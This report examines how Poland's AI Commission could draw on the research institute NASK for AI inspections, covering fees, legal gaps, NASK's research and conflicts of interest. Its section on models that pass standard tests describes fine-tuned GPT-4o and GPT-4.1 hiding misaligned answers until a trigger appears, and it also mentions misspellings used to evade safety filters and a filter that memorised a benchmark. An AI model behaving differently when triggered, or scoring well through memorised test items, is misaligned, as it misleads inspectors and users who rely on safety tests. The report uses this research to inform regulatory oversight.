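The inspector then writes a report, and the call centre has 14 days to sign it or object. If the report shows a breach, the AI Commission issues recommendations, normally with at least 30 days to comply. The Commission can open formal proceedings if the call centre ignores the recommendations, or as soon as the evidence points to a breach. The proceedings may last up to six months. The Commission's members then decide by simple majority whether a breach took place and whether to impose a fine. NASK has no part in that vote. An appeal suspends the fine until the court rules.

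The law is less clear about the position of NASK's experts. Its general secrecy rule covers experts invited to meetings and visiting inspectors from other EU countries, but does not mention people who help under Article 55. A separate rule requires confidentiality from anyone "carrying out inspection activities", which probably includes them. The law also guarantees the independence of ministry staff who act for the AI Commission, but not that of NASK's experts. The lack of a guarantee would matter most if the AI Commission inspected a system belonging to the ministry.

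### A token fee for expert work

The AI Commission pays a flat fee for each case of help from the police or NASK. The fee is 1.5 per cent of the official average monthly wage in the business sector for the last quarter of the previous year. That would be PLN 135 (roughly €30) at a wage of PLN 9,000, and PLN 180 at a wage of PLN 12,000. NASK would therefore receive about as much for testing an AI system as a company pays to apply for an individual opinion.

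Such a fee may be reasonable for police officers who keep order for an afternoon, but it would not cover one day of a specialist's time, and testing a complex system can take weeks. The low fee gives the AI Commission little financial reason to limit its requests, while NASK must fund the work from other sources. NASK must help, but the law does not specify how much time its experts must spend, so it could meet its duty with a short consultation when the AI Commission needed a thorough test.

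The AI Commission could try to hire NASK's specialists instead. But its staff are not allowed to also work for organisations that it and the minister supervise. If NASK counts as one of these because it supplies AI systems, its specialists would have to leave the institute to take the job. For long tests, a separate paid contract with NASK is the more practical choice, but the cost would have to fit within the AI Commission's yearly ceiling of about PLN 24 million. Otherwise, thorough testing will depend on NASK's own budget and the grants it receives from the minister.

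## What technical work does NASK do on AI safety, and does it suit a regulator's needs?

NASK's researchers study how to trace a model's training data, how to detect harmful text in Polish, and why some models pass safety tests but misbehave later. This expertise suits the technical side of an inspection, but NASK has much less expertise in discrimination and other fundamental rights issues. NASK also builds AI systems for the Polish state, and the AI Commission may have to inspect those systems.

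### The AI Safety Research Centre

The Ministry of Digital Affairs announced the AI Safety Research Centre on gov.pl on 9 December 2024, citing a growing need for safety and transparency in AI. NASK formed the centre from its existing AI division, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Security Research Centre at the Research and Academic Computer Network* (2025).

NASK's *AI Safety Research Center* lists five departments: biometrics and audiovisual analysis, text analysis, data science, medical AI, and the safety and transparency of AI models. It does not give staff numbers. Szymon Łukasik heads the Centre.

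The Polish word "bezpieczeństwo" means both safety (the system does not harm people) and security (attackers cannot break or misuse it). The OECD chose "security" and describes an emphasis on cybersecurity. NASK is inconsistent in English, using "safety" in the Centre's name but "security" in the name of the department that studies AI models.

The Centre's recent papers on language models are mostly about safety, and NASK has a separate division for cybersecurity research. But much of the Centre's other work applies AI to different problems. NASK's *Artificial intelligence* describes iris recognition, the analysis of disinformation and a system that helps surgeons place electrodes in the brain.

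### Tracing training data

In March 2026, NASK announced SAFEAI, a project led by Sebastian Cygert, who heads the department for AI safety and transparency. According to NASK's *Safe AI* (2026), the project covers training data, harmful output, and tests that a model cannot pass simply by having seen the answers.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for estimating what share of a collection of images a company used to train a model. One of the five authors, Jan Dubiński, works at NASK and Warsaw University of Technology. The team credits Polish and German research grants, not SAFEAI, so the method is evidence of NASK's expertise but not necessarily a result of that project.

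Suppose a photographer suspects that an image generator learned from some of her 1,000 pictures. Models tend to respond slightly differently to images they saw in training. The signal from one picture is weak, but a pattern may emerge across many. An earlier method required "shadow models", which are costly imitations of the model under test, and a set of similar pictures that were certainly not in the training data. The newer method needs neither:

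1. A different type of image generator makes an altered version of each picture. These versions are new, so the model cannot have trained on them.
2. The auditor passes the original pictures through part of the same generator. Both sets then carry similar digital traces, which might otherwise distort the comparison.
3. The auditor runs both sets through the model and records several signs of familiarity for each picture.
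4. A statistical method estimates the share of the originals that came from the training data.

The last step treats the originals as a mixture:

U(s) = π × M(s) + (1 − π) × N(s)

U is the distribution of familiarity scores, s, among the photographer's pictures. M is the distribution for pictures in the training data, N is the distribution for pictures outside it, and π is the share of the photographer's pictures used in training. The method estimates N from the altered pictures and uses that estimate to calculate π.

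Łapacz and colleagues tested five models on sets of 1,000 images. With the best statistical method for each model, the average error was 6 to 11 percentage points for the four models that build a picture piece by piece, and 22 points for the one diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture. If the company had used half of the photographer's pictures, a typical estimate for the diffusion model might be 28 or 72 per cent. Step 2 did not consistently improve the estimates for the first four models, and it made those for the diffusion model worse.

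The method's main advantage is that it needs little computing time. One test took about 43 minutes on a single A100, a common AI chip, whereas training one shadow model would take more than 1,500 hours.

The AI Commission could use such a method only in some cases. The experiments covered image models, not chatbots or recruitment tools. Some of the signals are invisible in a finished picture, so an inspector would need deeper access to the model than an ordinary user has. The researchers did not test cases in which the true share was zero, so the AI Commission would need a different method to check a company's claim that it had removed all intimate images from its training data.

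### Models that pass the standard tests

Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies: mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and adding to the bad examples a statement that presents the behaviour as acceptable. All three could make a model look safe in standard tests, but the harmful answers returned when a question resembled the training data.

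In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as code, the rate rose to 25 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1 per cent to 43 per cent.

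The trigger can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. The remedies also reduced the rate of bad answers when triggers were present, so they may still be worth using.

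This research is relevant to the AI Commission, which supervises products that Polish companies build on other companies' models. A supplier could in good faith present clean test results for a product with a hidden fault. If a bank had fine-tuned a chatbot on old sales calls, including some in which staff pressured customers, an inspector should ask for the transcripts and write test questions in the same style.

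### Harmful text in Polish

Most safety tests for language models are in English. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by NASK researchers, introduces one for Polish. The test has 900 questions and answers: 200 safe ones and 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm. The team also made a second version with typing errors and other small changes, because users can try to evade a filter by misspelling words such as "bomb".

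The team used the test to compare guard models, which flag unsafe questions and answers. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses harmful text or flags safe text.

| Guard model | Original text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on NASK's Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with translated data added | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the same added data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
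| PolyGuard-Qwen, without NASK's training | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4.1, given one example of each harm | 0.841 | 0.542 |

HerBERT, a small Polish model that is cheap to run, handled errors much better than the far larger Llama Guard. GPT-4.1 identified the kind of harm better than HerBERT did. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

NASK's test has an unusually high share of harmful text, while most real users ask harmless questions. *Safety Classification on 3,000 Polish user prompts (test)*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark results, gives NASK's HerBERT model a precision of 32 per cent, which works out at only 65 correct alerts out of about 206. The rival Bielik Guard scored 78 per cent. These figures probably come from Bielik Guard's developers, who had an interest in the result, but a regulator would still need to know how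 often NASK's filter raises a false alarm.

*Bielik Guard* (2026), the paper on the rival model, also criticises NASK's use of translated training data, which may not reflect how Poles write. It adds that NASK's licence restricts commercial use.

Publishing a test can also make it unreliable, because its items can end up in a model's training data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish safety filter, reports that the filter's training data contained 899 of the 900 items in NASK's test. It excludes the filter's near-perfect score because the model had memorised the answers. The AI Commission would therefore need tests that suppliers have not seen. In August 2026 NASK announced a grant of PLN 1.17 million for Cygert's Eval FM project, which will study memorisation and hidden "backdoors" in models.

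### International links and frontier models

NASK is connected to AI safety researchers abroad mainly through individuals. Dubiński is working with Truthful AI, Owain Evans's research group, through the Astra Fellowship. He previously took part in the MARS fellowship at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The consortium that now develops Poland's PLLuM language models also held a technical workshop with the French company Mistral AI at NASK in September 2025.

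There is no public evidence that NASK tests the most advanced models before their release or has an agreement with a foreign government's AI safety institute. Its researchers have experimented on commercial models, but through services that other customers can also use. This gap matters less for the AI Commission because the European AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

### NASK's part in PLLuM

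Wrocław University of Science and Technology led the original PLLuM consortium of six institutions, including NASK, with funding from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 models, the first of which came out in early 2025. Fourteen of the paper's roughly 100 authors are from NASK.

NASK's AI Safety Research Centre then took over coordinating the models' further development and their introduction in public administration, within a new consortium called HIVE, according to Science in Poland, a service of the Polish Press Agency.

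The developers tried to make the models safe at several stages. Łukasik told Science in Poland that they had signed agreements with publishers to use text archives. They trained the commercial versions on about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and the non-commercial versions, for which more text was available, on about 150 billion. Human trainers also produced about 40,000 interactions, including 3,500 longer conversations, to teach the models how to respond and when to refuse.

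Kocoń and colleagues added a module that checks the models' answers with fixed rules and trained classifiers. NASK's researchers have also looked for weaknesses in Polish models by using another language model to write harmful questions, sorted by type of risk and style of attack. Seweryn's *Localizing AI Safety* also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a chatbot that refuses everything would be safe but useless.

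The consortium built a prototype assistant that answers questions about public services from a checked collection of documents. In November 2024 the ministry was starting work with the consortium and the state's central IT centre to bring PLLuM into public services. NASK's *Thematic Research Plan* (2026) describes the model as "already widely adopted", but names no offices that use it and gives no user numbers.

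### What the AI Commission could use

| Subject of a check | What NASK offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Estimates of whether a model learned from a given collection | Tested on images; does not measure bias or data quality |
| Robustness | Tests with spelling errors and hidden triggers | Covers language models, not systems that score or rank people |
| Cybersecurity | Incident response and a research division | Work on detecting backdoors in AI models is only starting |
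| Deepfakes | The DROZD detector | NASK's announcements give no error rates |
| Emotion recognition | Research on biometrics and speech | Exceptions to the ban are legal questions |
| Medical AI | A department that builds medical systems | Building them is different from judging clinical evidence |
| Discrimination and human oversight | General data analysis | No comparable line of published work |

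NASK is a good match for two of the AI Commission's early priorities, emotion recognition at work and the labelling of deepfakes. In November 2025, a doctoral student at NASK presented research on recognising emotions in speech. A deepfake detector could help find unlabelled fakes, but the Commission should know how often it is wrong before relying on it as evidence.

NASK's technical work will suit a regulator's needs less well once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Its data scientists could calculate whether a recruitment tool rejects more women than men, but deciding whether the difference is justified would take knowledge of employment and equality law. Checking human oversight might mean watching whether recruiters ever overrule the software, which is closer to social research than to computer science.

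### Can NASK inspect what it helps to build?

The AI Commission may inspect institutions that use AI as well as companies, according to TVP Info's report on the bill. If a city's PLLuM chatbot gave residents dangerous advice, the AI Commission could ask NASK to help investigate. NASK would then be examining a model it helped develop and whose use in government it coordinates. The minister who supervises NASK also paid for the model. A critical report could damage NASK's reputation and its chances of further grants.

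NASK's choice of test could also favour its own products, even if its experts were honest. The PL-Guard data includes answers from PLLuM models, and NASK trained its filter on examples from the same collection as the test. A chatbot with NASK's filter might therefore do better on that test than with real users. NASK might also judge a product that used Bielik Guard too harshly, because Bielik Guard competes with its own filter.

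There are still good reasons to use NASK. People who have built a model know where to look for faults, and Poland has few such specialists. The AI Commission still makes the decision, and the inspected organisation can object to the report. If one organisation supplied both the model and the chatbot, the case would normally go to the AI Office instead.

These safeguards would be weaker if NASK's experts overlooked a fault, because the AI Commission might have no reason to open a case and the inspected office would have no reason to object. The law also does not guarantee that NASK's experts are independent.

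The AI Commission could reduce the risk by not using NASK to examine PLLuM products, or by having someone else choose the tests and check the results. It could turn to the National Institute of Telecommunications, though the same minister supervises both it and NASK, or to the Centre for Credible AI, a Polish project that plans to develop methods and standards for auditing AI models. The Centre would probably need a paid contract.
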